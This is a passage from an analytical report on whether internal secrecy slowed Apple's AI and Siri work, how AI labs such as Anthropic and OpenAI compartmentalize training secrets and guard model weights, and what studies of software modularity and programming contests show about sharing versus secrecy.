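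Professors know a lot about recruitment because they see where their students go and hear why, but they knew much less about how Apple's teams worked with each other. The claim that AI teams were unaware of similar work came from unnamed sources, and the summaries give no case of two teams solving the same problem. 9to5Mac said isolation had hurt Apple Maps, but did not explain what the Maps developers would have learned from anyone else.

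### Apple lets its researchers publish

Apple first made an exception in August 2016, when it let its scientists publish a paper on differential privacy. This technique adds random noise to data so that a company can learn about its users as a group without learning much about any one of them. eWeek's *Apple deeply serious about AI and machine learning, says report* mentions the paper and quotes a critic who called Apple "the NSA of AI", after the American electronic spying agency.

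Apple had just given the journalist Steven Levy a rare look inside its machine learning work. iDownloadBlog's *A fascinating look at how artificial intelligence and machine learning work at Apple* reported that executives told him machine learning had halved Siri's error rate. The article also described engineers sharing their results, which conflicts with Clark's account from the year before. Apple arranged Levy's interviews and wanted to look good, while Clark's sources may have described only the most closely guarded teams. Both accounts could be right if Apple shared general methods among its engineers but hid the products those methods were for.

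The larger change came that December, when Russ Salakhutdinov, a director of AI research at Apple, told a conference in Barcelona that the company would let its AI researchers publish. Boyle thought it highly likely that Siri would now improve much faster (*Apple is going to start publishing its AI research to improve Siri*). In July 2017 Apple started a research website, the Apple Machine Learning Journal (Vanian, 2017, *Apple Just Got More Public About Its Artificial Intelligence Plans*).

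The decision addressed the professors' main complaint. It changed what researchers could tell people outside Apple, but none of these reports mentions a change in what they could tell colleagues. Siri's later troubles are therefore some evidence that the ban on publishing had not been its main problem, but they are weak evidence about the effect of internal secrecy.

### Rival plans for Siri

Senior leaders in the Siri group were already fighting over territory and the assistant's direction when Apple hired John Giannandrea, who became its head of AI, in 2018. More than three dozen former employees described the group to The Information in 2023, according to MacRumors' *Report Details Turmoil Behind Apple's AI Efforts*.

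Some of the problems they described resembled the effects of secrecy but had other causes. Siri's engineers could not find out how many people used the assistant or how often, because Siri's leaders did not want to invest in tools to measure it and nobody used the data that Apple did collect. Machine learning engineers could not study the mistakes they were supposed to fix, because Apple's designers repeatedly rejected a feature for reporting bad answers. The designers kept this information from the engineers who needed it to protect Siri's image, since they wanted the assistant to appear "all-knowing".

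In 2019, a team began rewriting Siri from scratch in a project called Blackbird. The new version would have been lighter and faster, and would have let app developers supply many of its functions. Two senior leaders pushed a competing project, Siri X, which aimed only to move Siri's existing processing onto the device for privacy. Siri X won, and Apple reassigned hundreds of people from Blackbird to it. Blackbird failed because of a disagreement between managers, not because it was hidden from colleagues. Employees had seen demonstrations of it and liked them.

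### The delay announced in 2025

In June 2024, Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a collection of AI features. Apple showed a new Siri that could search a user's email and messages to work out when her mother's flight would land and where they were having lunch. The demonstration surprised members of the Siri team. A former employee told The Information that they had never seen these abilities working, according to 9to5Mac's *This is how Apple’s big Siri shake-up happened, per report*. The only new feature switched on in their test devices was a coloured ribbon that pulsed around the edge of the screen.

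Apple can switch features on for some testers and off for others, so a working version may have existed despite the team's surprise. Later events suggest that it didn't. Apple aimed to release the new Siri in April 2025. A few weeks earlier, Craig Federighi, the head of software, tried a test version on his own phone and was shocked that many of the promised features did not work, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted in *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI* on the blog mjtsai (2025).

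The Siri team had not settled on a design either. According to The Information, the team first considered using a small language model on the phone for simple jobs such as setting an alarm, and a large one in the cloud for harder jobs such as booking a car. The team called them Mini Mouse and Mighty Mouse. Then Siri's leaders decided to build one large model for everything, which meant moving back to the cloud after years of moving Siri onto the device. More changes of direction followed, and some frustrated employees left.

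The main technical fault, as Bloomberg described it, was that Apple had divided Siri's code in two, with old code for familiar jobs such as alarms and new code for requests that used personal data. Individual features could look fine, but they started to fail when engineers merged the code and tested everything together. This resembles the late integration that caused trouble for the first AirPods. But Apple split Siri's code to get the features out sooner, and Bloomberg did not attribute the split to secrecy.

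In March 2025, Apple postponed the features. Robby Walker, who then led Siri, told staff that the reason was quality, according to press extracts collected by the Wisconsin School of Business. The Information later reported that the announcement completely surprised Apple's AI researchers because they had heard only praise for their work until then, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple almost open-sourced its AI models, here’s why it didn’t*.

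This is one of the clearest reported cases of Apple's AI staff not knowing something important about their own work. Executives may have kept the decision quiet because news of a delay would affect customers and investors, and many companies would do the same. It is harder to explain why researchers did not know the product was failing. The need-to-know rule is an unlikely reason, since Federighi also seems to have learned very late how bad things were, and nobody would have denied him access. A more ordinary explanation is that managers on the project did not pass on bad news.

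### Who should lead AI

Executives had already met early in 2025 to decide what to recommend to Tim Cook, then chief executive. *Apple makes changes to Siri leadership* (Nusca, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to deliver products. Mike Rockwell, who had led work on the Vision Pro headset, volunteered to fix Siri.

Rockwell thought he would replace Giannandrea as the head of all AI, but Federighi thought he should run only Siri and report to Federighi. Rockwell began to back away from the job but eventually accepted it on Federighi's terms, according to AppleInsider's *One fateful meeting in 2025 put Apple Intelligence and Siri on the right course*. Cook, who usually left such matters to his deputies, also started making decisions about AI himself. 9to5Mac's *New report details Apple’s AI shakeup* quotes Bloomberg's Mark Gurman as writing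 that Cook was "unilaterally making decisions about Apple's plans for the technology".

For most of 2025, Siri therefore belonged to Federighi's organisation while the models it was supposed to use belonged to Giannandrea's. Apple ended this split in December. Apple (2025) announced that Giannandrea would retire and that Amar Subramanya, who had worked at Google for 16 years and then at Microsoft, would take over the models and AI research, reporting to Federighi. The rest of Giannandrea's organisation went to two other executives.

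### Departures from the model team

Meanwhile, Apple was losing the people who built its foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many features rely on. Ruoming Pang, who led the team, left for Meta in July 2025. By the end of that month, Bowen Zhang had become the fourth Apple AI expert to join Meta. Tom Gunter, one of Apple's most senior language model researchers, had left after eight years. The *Financial Times* counted around a dozen AI staff who left for rivals between January and early August. In October, Ke Yang left for Meta, shortly after Apple put him in charge of AI web search. The blog mjtsai collected these reports.

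Money partly explains the departures. Meta and OpenAI were offering packages worth millions of dollars, and Apple told the remaining members of the model team that it was reconsidering their pay. But The Information's report on the departures, headlined "It's Not Just Money", also described a dispute over openness. Early in 2025, the model team wanted to release several models as open-source software to show its progress and get help from outside researchers. Federighi refused. He told Pang in an email that other companies had already released plenty of such models. People familiar with the matter told The Information that he was more worried the public would think Apple had compromised too much to make its models fit on an iPhone.

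About eight years after Apple first let its researchers publish, it was still limiting what they could show outsiders, reportedly because of embarrassment rather than fear of a competitor. The refusal may have made Apple less attractive to researchers, but no source says that Pang left because of it.

The model team also learned, apparently from press reports, that Apple was considering replacing the team's work with models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026), citing The Information, reports that some members complained that Apple had not told them enough about how it would use their models, which made it harder to compete with outside alternatives.

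A model can be good at long conversations and poor at choosing the right app for a request, and a team that doesn't know which of these matters may spend months improving the wrong skill. Of the complaints from 2025, this one fits compartmentalization best. But the people training a model for Siri would seem to have an obvious need to know what Siri will use it for, so somebody may have applied the rule too strictly. Or perhaps nobody could have told them, because Siri's leaders kept changing the plan.

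### Google's help and a new chief executive

In January 2026, Apple announced that it would use Google's Gemini models for future AI features, including Siri. It presented the results in June. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) pointed out that Apple had promised the new Siri two years earlier and that rivals had since moved on to agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Rockwell said the overhaul took so long because Apple had rebuilt Siri from the ground up, according to Christoffel's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (2026).

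Apple wanted to show that the new Siri was not simply Google's product. "The amount of Google Assistant we use is none," Federighi said, as quoted in MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). He said that Apple does not use the models Google offers its own customers, the systems that run them, or Google Search as a source of answers. *Apple quiere dejarlo claro* (Luis A., 2026) describes the partnership as help developing and deploying particular models designed for Apple's own system. That is still a great deal of help, since Apple had struggled to make good models.

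Apple planned to release the new Siri in autumn, as part of iOS 27. By early November it was testing iOS 27.3 with the public, and Gurman was reporting plans for a Siri that would act more like an agent. Apple also intends to keep developing its own models, especially ones that run on its devices.

John Ternus, who became chief executive in September, told Federighi in a private meeting to speed up the software plans and go beyond obligatory improvements to Siri, according to Gurman's report as summarised by Rechsteiner (2026), in *Bericht*. Ternus was frustrated that Apple did not treat AI as urgently as its competitors did. Gurman described Federighi as an AI sceptic who worries about privacy, security and jobs, and who tends to argue until the other side gives up. Five months earlier, Gurman had reported that Federighi now saw AI as central to Apple's software for years to come. Perhaps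 Federighi is more committed than he was in 2022 but less than Ternus would like. Rockwell is considering whether to stay at Apple, according to Levytam (2026), in *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans*.

Ternus is also removing layers of management. In September, Apple dismissed engineering programme managers in hardware, including about half a dozen directors, and made small cuts to its Siri and AI software teams, according to *Apple's new CEO cuts managers and budgets, Bloomberg reports* (Constantin, 2026). MacTechNews' *Ternus baut Apple um* adds that Apple has moved its hardware teams closer together and that design and product development now cooperate more.

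None of these reports mentions a change to internal secrecy. Having fewer managers might let engineers deal with each other more directly, but it could also leave them more isolated. Programme managers generally keep teams' schedules aligned and carry information between them, and Apple's engineers may depend on these managers more than engineers elsewhere do, because they often can't ask another team themselves.

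### Explanations other than secrecy

Apple was late to commit to AI. Around 2015, Dan Riccio, then head of hardware, argued that the executive team needed an AI leader, but other executives were not receptive. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Giannandrea told employees that he did not think such chatbots added much value for users. Federighi had also been sceptical of AI, because he preferred software whose behaviour he could specify in advance, but trying language models convinced him of their potential.

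Apple's AI team also had less money for chips than its rivals, and a shortage of chips delays experiments even when colleagues share their work freely. In early 2023, Giannandrea asked for more AI chips, and Cook approved doubling the team's chip budget. Luca Maestri, the finance chief, then cut the increase to less than half that amount and encouraged the team to use its existing chips more efficiently. Apple's data centres had about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and they were more than five years old. Microsoft, Google and Meta were buying hundreds of thousands. These figures come from a *New York Times* report summarised in *How Apple Fumbled Siri’s AI Makeover*, on the blog mjtsai (2025).

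Apple's insistence on running models on the device made the technical problem harder. A phone has much less memory and power than a data centre, so Apple had to shrink its models, which sharply reduced their performance. For a time the company also told its engineers to build features only with its own models, so a Siri engineer could not use a better one from outside. Federighi relaxed that rule in 2025. Apple's wish to protect customers' privacy motivated much of the on-device work and also limited the data the company could learn from. A company can keep its customers' data private and still let its engineers talk to each other, though people sometimes confuse privacy with secrecy.

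Apple's AI leadership was also divided. More than half a dozen former members of Giannandrea's group told The Information that poor leadership had caused the group's failures. Federighi's software organisation had meanwhile built its own AI team, Intelligent Systems, which colleagues credited with many of the Apple Intelligence features that did ship.

Apple's two AI groups knew a good deal about each other, which suggests that compartmentalization wasn't why they were separate. Engineers nicknamed Giannandrea's AI/ML group "AIMLess", and its higher pay, faster promotions and longer holidays caused conflicts. When the models performed badly on phones, members of the model team thought they were being blamed for a step that was the software group's job. Resentment like this may keep people from sharing much, even when they have permission.

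### How much secrecy explains

Big Technology's *It's Time for Apple to End Its Culture of Secrecy* argued that the trouble with Apple Intelligence called for a cultural reset and an end to silos (teams that work in isolation). Secrecy and silos often occur together, but they need different remedies. Apple can change a rule that stops two teams from talking, but the teams may stay apart afterward if their leaders are competing for control of AI.

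Most of the reported evidence that secrecy itself held back Apple's AI work is older. Before 2017, Apple forbade researchers to publish, stopped new ones from announcing their jobs, and reportedly kept AI teams unaware of similar work. Apple probably lost some good recruits because of the first two restrictions, at a time when other companies were building large research groups. That could have had effects for years, since strong researchers attract others. The evidence from 2025 is the refusal to release models, and perhaps the model team's complaint about guidance. The fights over Siri, the design changes, the failed attempt to merge code and the surprise delay all point to poor coordination. Secrecy may have made some of these problems worse, but nobody has shown that it caused them.

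OpenAI reportedly shares the details of some projects only with staff admitted to them, yet it moved far ahead of Apple. Apple developed the first iPhone under much tighter restrictions than any reported for Siri. These examples show that secrecy need not stop a company that has a clear plan and enough resources, but not that secrecy is harmless, because OpenAI also had far more computing power devoted to the problem and leaders who were committed to it from the start.

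Apple's partial recovery is more informative. Between March 2025 and June 2026, it put Siri and the models under one executive, allowed outside models, made the deal with Google and produced the assistant it had previously failed to build, all without any reported loosening of the need-to-know rule. Google's help makes it impossible to say how much the reorganisation achieved alone, but Apple evidently did not have to relax its internal secrecy to get a working product.

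Nearly all of the inside evidence comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg and The Information, many of whom had left Apple unhappy. Such people tend to remember bad managers and lost arguments. Some may have taken Apple's constant internal secrecy for granted, so their accounts could understate it. To show that secrecy did serious harm, someone would have to describe an AI team stuck on a problem that another Apple team had already solved, where secrecy rules kept the first team from finding out. No such case has become well known in more than a decade of reporting on Siri's troubles.

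## What frontier AI developers restrict inside their own companies

Frontier AI developers, which train some of the most capable AI models, also keep some information from their own staff. Anthropic has limited who knows about particular training methods, and OpenAI has reportedly limited who may learn about particular projects. The evidence comes mostly from an executive's interviews, press reports based on unnamed sources and a former employee's blog post. It is weaker than the sworn filings on Apple's car project, and the secrets differ in some ways from Apple's.

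### What an AI developer can divide

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Nobody could memorise them, so a thief has to move a lot of data, which gives the company a chance to notice. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Most employees can do their jobs without a copy, by sending the model questions and reading its answers. Researchers who study a model's internal workings are an exception, because they need to run experiments on the weights themselves.

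An *algorithmic secret* is an unpublished method that makes training cheaper or models better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. An engineer who moves to another company can reproduce a few lines from memory. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei said that some secrets amount to a one-line equation while others are more complicated.

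Training code is the software that prepares the data and runs the training across thousands of chips. It contains the algorithmic secrets along with much ordinary engineering. The company also has the results of its experiments, including the failures, and a rival who obtained them would know which ideas to skip. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote on his blog calv.info in July 2025 that most ideas there start as small experiments and the promising ones go into a bigger training run.

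Of AI developers' secrets, product plans are the most like Apple's, and they matter mainly until launch. A training method stays valuable until competitors find it or something better.

### Reading the code and knowing what matters in it

An engineer who can read all the training code may still not know which parts are valuable. Suppose the code has 300 settings, and one of them, a formula for how fast the model adjusts its numbers as training goes on, halves the cost of training. Without the experiment results, someone reading the code would see little to distinguish that formula from the other 299 settings. But a colleague who hears about the formula at lunch could use it at another company without having seen any of the code.

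A company could therefore let its engineers read the code but restrict only the results and discussion of them. Engineers could still trace faults into other teams' code, as they do at Google, but fewer people would know which methods were worth taking.

This protects the company better against gossip than against theft. A thief who copies the whole codebase can run it unchanged and benefit from the formula without understanding it. Comments and change history often explain why somebody added a line. Where they don't, the thief can switch settings off one at a time and measure the effect, although each test uses computing power.

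### Anthropic's compute multipliers in 2023

Patel asked Amodei how Anthropic had kept the design of its Claude models from leaking when competitors had been less successful. Amodei replied that over the previous few months, the company had begun telling people about each of its *compute multipliers* only if they needed to know. Compute multipliers are improvements to a model's design that make training more efficient, which has the same effect as adding computing power. Under this policy, very few people could leak all of the secrets, though more could leak one.

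Amodei called this the standard strategy of intelligence agencies and resistance cells, much as Apple's Jon Rubinstein had talked of "cells" in 2000.

In a made-up example of what the division protects, a company has ten methods, each with a multiplier of 1.2. This means that a training run using one of them produces as good a model as a run with 1.2 times the computing power would without it. If the methods work independently, their effects multiply, so all ten give 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. A competitor who learns one method can train an equally good model with about 17% less computing power, while one who learns all ten needs about 84% less. Real methods overlap, so the total would usually be smaller, and one secret may be worth more than the other nine together. Amodei estimated in 2025 that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of AI roughly fourfold each year, which is about the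 combined effect of eight independent methods of this size.

Someone still has to combine the methods, because a large training run uses every method that helps, just as a complete build of the iPhone's software contains every team's code. The people who assemble and debug the run will probably learn most of the methods. French-Owen wrote that the best research managers at OpenAI connect many separate research efforts and bring them together in a bigger training run. They couldn't do that if they each knew only one method. A company can therefore keep this group small, but it can't eliminate it.

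Amodei did not explain who decided which employees needed to know a secret, or whether Anthropic also restricted access to the relevant code. He compared the company's security with that of other firms of 150 people. At that size, a manager can restrict a secret by choosing whom to invite to a meeting. He thought a company of 1,000 people who all knew every secret would certainly contain a leaker and a spy. He urged other AI companies to divide their secrets too.

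Compartmentalization was meant to protect ideas, and the model weights needed separate protection. Anthropic aimed to make stealing its model cost more than training one from scratch. Amodei said the company had not reached that goal, and that a state would succeed if it made the theft its top priority.

### What Anthropic has said since

In 2025, two years after Anthropic had started dividing its secrets, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he was sure people were trying to steal AI companies' algorithmic secrets and that they might be succeeding. He asked the US government for more help against industrial espionage, apparently because he did not think companies could solve the problem alone.

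Anthropic's later statements deal more with insiders in general. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from AI (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic must now protect against insider threats and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Under one security level in an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic did not have to guard against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights.

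Need-to-know rules do little to restrain a chief executive, who can claim to need anything, and Apple's rules restrict its most senior people least. Protection against executives has to come from technical controls, such as a system that releases a copy of the model weights only when several people approve.

Anthropic also plans to monitor its staff's work. Blockchain News reports that the company's safety roadmap calls for comprehensive records of all critical AI development work, which AI would analyse for signs of insider threats. Apple's logs helped investigators after Xiaolang Zhang had resigned, but software that analysed such records continuously might raise an alarm while an engineer was still copying files. It would not detect an engineer who remembered a one-line equation. Blockchain News also reports that outside reviewers will get Anthropic's risk reports with few or no redactions,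 so some people who learn sensitive details won't be employees.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Rules against insider theft do not specify which employees may learn about a training method, so it is unclear whether the company still compartmentalizes knowledge of its compute multipliers as it did in 2023. It has grown far beyond 150 people since then, which makes informal compartmentalization harder to maintain.

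### OpenAI's information tenting

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had overhauled its internal security. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* attributes the details to several people close to the company. One of the measures was *information tenting*, which limits a project's details to staff admitted to it.

The report's example was o1, code-named Strawberry, a model that OpenAI developed in 2024 to reason through problems before answering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, people working on o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who had been granted access. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* says the rule applied to shared office space, where only cleared employees could talk about o1 and everyone else had to stay quiet or go elsewhere. In both accounts, people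 on the project had to consider who could hear them, as Apple's engineers do.

At first OpenAI's rule was crude. *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) quotes one person who told the newspaper, "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing." An engineer who keeps the computers running during a training run needs to know how much memory the new model takes and how often to save its progress, but not how the model learns to reason. Under an all-or-nothing rule, OpenAI would have to either tell her the whole secret or do without her help.

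The same person said that OpenAI had since started giving more people access to the parts of a project they needed without telling them the rest. Apple did something similar on its car project, where a lawyer could be cleared to know about the project without being able to open the circuit diagrams. OpenAI's change probably meant that more people knew something about each project and fewer knew all of it. SiliconANGLE also reports that tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, but does not say by how much.

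OpenAI also introduced measures including fingerprint scans at some doors, computers with no internet connection, and a rule that internal systems stay offline unless somebody approves a connection. These make it harder to get two terabytes of model weights out of the company, but they don't stop an employee from describing a method to a friend.

### Whether DeepSeek was the reason

Accounts differ on why OpenAI tightened its security. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, and OpenAI accused it of distillation, or training a model on the answers of another company's model. A person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode had made the company "much more rigorous", according to OODA Loop. The Decoder reports that OpenAI called the changes part of a broader investment in security and denied that any one incident had prompted them.

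The timing suggests both are partly right. McKay dates the first changes to the summer of 2024, months before DeepSeek's release, and OpenAI applied tenting to o1 while developing it that year. DeepSeek may have sped up work already under way.

But tenting can't prevent distillation, because outsiders can get a model's answers through the public product. OpenAI could make this harder by limiting how many questions a customer may ask or by looking for suspicious accounts. Hiding o1 from other employees would instead protect the method behind the model.

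### A shared repository at a secretive company

French-Owen worked at OpenAI from May 2024 until June 2025, so he was there during o1's development and the tightening that followed. He called it "a very secretive place" and said he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. The company had several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and it guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely than other information. He linked this secrecy to the heavy outside scrutiny the company faced. He regularly read company news in the press before he heard it at work.

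But he also described a "giant monorepo", written mostly in Python, that held everything from carefully engineered libraries to throwaway experiments by new PhDs. He had seen about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as queue management, which suggests that he could read well beyond his own team's code. When his team needed help to launch Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, two experienced ChatGPT engineers joined the next day. They could hardly have helped so quickly if they had first had to wait for access to the code.

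Duplicated work, which Apple's critics blame on secrecy, was also common in a repository that many OpenAI teams shared. Besides the duplicated libraries, three or four Codex prototypes were circulating before the company decided to launch one. French-Owen attributed this to OpenAI's habit of letting small groups start things without asking permission. Even when engineers can look for an existing library, they may find it quicker to write their own.

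It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept the code for o1 out of that repository. Of the summaries of the *Financial Times* report, only SiliconANGLE's says that tenting restricted access to code and data as well as conversations. French-Owen never claimed that every employee could read every file. He worked on products, and might not have noticed if he lacked access to a research project he had no reason to open. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI shared its product code widely and restricted some research code, but the only evidence is one sentence in a secondhand report and what one engineer happened to see.

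OpenAI also investigates leaks. In *Source*, a report for The Information, Palazzolo wrote that its security staff use a special version of ChatGPT that can read the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. The tool compares news articles with access logs to find out who had seen the leaked information. Apple can start from its list of disclosed employees in a similar way, but that list records who was approved to see information rather than who opened it. OpenAI's tool also has to be guarded carefully, since anyone who gained control of it would get around many of the company's internal divisions.

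In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company described this as misconduct by people with access to confidential material. In most of Apple's cases too, the accused had authorised access to what they allegedly took.

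### Google and Meta

In 2015, Google allowed restrictions on some files in its open codebase, and an AI training method would be an obvious candidate for them. But that policy covered all of Google and predates today's language models, so it is weak evidence of how Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, handles its code now.

More recent complaints from DeepMind concern what employees may tell the public. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that staff in London were increasingly frustrated with legally binding limits on what they can say. A company can impose such limits while still letting colleagues talk fairly openly with each other. A company that shares its secrets with many employees depends more on their silence, because more of them have something to reveal.

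Facebook's owner, Meta, also has a history of using a monorepo. French-Owen noticed that many of OpenAI's engineers had come from Meta, and that important parts of OpenAI's infrastructure reminded him of Meta. Engineers who are used to reading everyone's code may well build their next employer's systems the same way. This is little evidence of how Meta treats its own AI models, since it could restrict their training methods without closing the rest of its code.

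### How the practices compare with Apple's

| Practice | What the company divides | Who decides | Whether the code is split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's car project, 2018 | Knowledge of the project, its documents and its technical databases | A disclosed sponsor asks and an administrator approves | Access to databases is split; less is known about source code |
| Anthropic, 2023 (Patel) | Knowledge of each compute multiplier | Amodei did not say | Amodei did not say |
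| OpenAI's tenting, from 2024 (The Decoder, SiliconANGLE) | Projects such as o1 | Unclear | Discussion is split; code too, according to SiliconANGLE alone |
| OpenAI more generally, 2024–25 (French-Owen) | Slack workspaces and financial figures | Unclear | Many teams share one repository |
| Google, 2015 | A small share of files, including important algorithms | Engineers can restrict individual files | Over 99% is open to all engineers |

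OpenAI's tenting is the closest to Apple's system, because both companies grant access by project. Anthropic's scheme divided knowledge by method, which makes "need to know" harder to apply. A manager can list who works on a product, but a better way of choosing training data could help every model the company makes, so nearly everyone who trains models has some reason to know about it. Anthropic would have to either tell most of its researchers or let some of them work without a method that would improve their results.

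A launch doesn't end the need for secrecy, since OpenAI still had reason to hide how it had trained o1 after releasing it. People admitted to such a project have to keep the secret until others work it out, and nobody can tell them when that will be. Around 2017 Amodei wrote a memo about what makes AI improve with scale and showed it to only a few people. He was partly inspired by the physicist Leo Szilard, who had kept his early work on nuclear energy secret. By 2023 Amodei still had not published the memo, but he told Patel he doubted it contained anything people didn't already know.

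## What research shows about secrecy and the pace of technical work

Testimony from Apple can't show how much secrecy slows work. Studies done elsewhere come closer by comparing people who share their work with people who don't. An older argument from software design is that programmers do better when they know less about each other's code. That argument is mostly not about secrecy like Apple's, though it could seem to justify it.

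### Hiding details behind an interface

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, argued that each module of a program should hide a design decision that is likely to change. Other parts of the program should use the module only through an interface that reveals as little as possible about how it works. Separate groups could then start work sooner, since they would mainly have to agree on function names and the values that go in and out.

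Parnas's example was a small program that stores lines of text and prints an alphabetical index of them. To save space, it packs four characters into each unit of memory. In a conventional design, every module that handles the text relies on this format, so switching to one character per unit means changing all of them. In his design, the other modules call a function that returns, for instance, the third character of the second word in line five. If the format changes, only the storage module has to change.

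Suppose this function sometimes returns the wrong character at the end of a line. A programmer working on the printing module reads the storage code, finds the mistake and tells the code's owner. She has seen the hidden details, but her own code still uses only the function, so the storage team can still change the format. She would cause trouble only if she used those details to fetch characters directly from memory. Many programming languages can block this without stopping anyone from reading the code. Unlike Apple's rule, which limits what people may learn, Parnas's limits only what their code may depend on.

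Parnas also sometimes kept information from programmers. His slides *Modularization by Information Hiding* describe a class project with "limited information distribution". He divided the class into five groups of four, one group for each module, and every student worked alone from the group's specification. This produced four versions of each module, so the program could be assembled in 4⁵, or 1,024, ways. The class tested 25 of these combinations and got them to work. So people can write compatible parts without seeing each other's code if somebody has specified the parts well. But Parnas estimated that a good programmer could write such a program alone in a week or two, and specifications for large products are rarely so complete.

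Fred Brooks had done the opposite at IBM in the 1960s, giving every programmer on the operating system for the System/360 computer a copy of the project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. In 1975 he dismissed Parnas's idea as a "recipe for disaster". In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) conceded, "Parnas was right, and I was wrong." He still thought either approach could end badly. Programmers who don't know exactly how the code behind an interface behaves will write bugs, and he repeated Harlan Mills's argument that public code improves quality because colleagues spot each other's mistakes.

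Brooks took Parnas to mean that programmers are most effective when shielded from the internal details of other people's modules. That sounds more like Apple, but a company can spare its engineers from reading 10,000 pages and still let them look something up. *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, by Parnas, Clements and Weiss, proposes a guide to help designers and maintainers find the relevant parts of a complicated program, which would be of little use to maintainers who couldn't open those parts.

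Modules do make secrecy easier, though. *Modularity and Intellectual Property Protection* (Baldwin and Henkel, 2015) presents a mathematical model of a company whose staff might leave and set up a rival. When the company splits its knowledge into modules, fewer people know each part and each part is worth less on its own. The ruler of Saxony used this method in the eighteenth century to protect his monopoly on European porcelain. He had the dying inventor teach one successor to make the paste and another to make the glaze, so that neither could copy the whole process.

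Dividing the secret suited porcelain making because one man could mix paste without knowing how to make glaze. Baldwin and Henkel warn that people working within a single module have to share what they know or risk failure. Secrecy therefore does the least harm when a company divides its secrets along the same lines as its tasks. Baldwin and Henkel did not measure how much theft this prevents or how much it slows work.

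### A programming contest with and without sharing

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested different sharing rules in a two-week contest on TopCoder, a website for competitive programmers. The problem came from Harvard Medical School. Contestants had to write a program that identified which gene segments made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences, and software scored every submission for speed and accuracy.

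The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries, and a little under half were professionals. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by skill and randomly assigned one person from each successive set of three to each of three groups, so the groups were about equally good. In one group, everyone could read every submission as soon as it arrived. In another, contestants saw each other's scores but no code until the end. The third group kept its code private for the first week and shared it in the second week.

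Each group competed for $1,000 a week. In any group that shared code throughout, half of the prize money went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

| Result | Shared only at the end | Shared from the second week | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different technical approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
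| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Constant sharing reduced effort. Fewer people took part, and survey respondents reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 in the group that shared only at the end. One likely reason is that anyone who posted a good idea also helped competitors. The number of submissions measures effort less reliably, because some contestants may have hidden code from others, and some may have needed fewer attempts since they could start from a working program.

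Yet the group that shared throughout produced the best program by a wide margin. Almost everyone who submitted code in that group had read other contestants' code, with an average of about 34 earlier submissions each. They focused on a few promising approaches and kept improving them. The group that worked privately tried more approaches but spent much of its effort on poor ones. Sharing did not help the typical contestant, who scored about as low as the typical contestant in the private group.

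The contestants who shared happened to settle on an approach that worked. On another problem they might all have followed an early leader into a dead end, and Boudreau and Lakhani caution against expecting open sharing to win in general. They also ran each version only once, to keep the groups large, so luck could explain part of the difference in top scores. They put more weight on the trade-off, in which early sharing makes it easier to build on other people's work but weakens the incentive to contribute and narrows the search.

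The contest is most like a company where several researchers look for a better way to do the same thing, such as training a model. Apple's engineers mostly work on different parts of a product and may not know that another team has the same problem. Contestants in the private group knew that they had rivals and how well those rivals were doing, so their secrecy was milder than Apple's. Employees also get a salary and can't simply drop out, which should make the loss of effort smaller. They may still hold back an idea if a colleague would get the credit.

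### Working apart for a while

A laboratory experiment gave a less favourable result for constant sharing. For *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (2018), Bernstein, Shore and Lazer asked people in groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 attempts. Some saw their partners' routes after every attempt, some after every third, and some never.

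Groups that always saw each other's routes found the shortest one in 33.3% of trials, compared with 44.1% for groups that never did and 48.3% for groups that looked every third time. The gap between the last two could easily be chance. But groups that never shared had worse routes on average than groups that shared occasionally or constantly, which did equally well.

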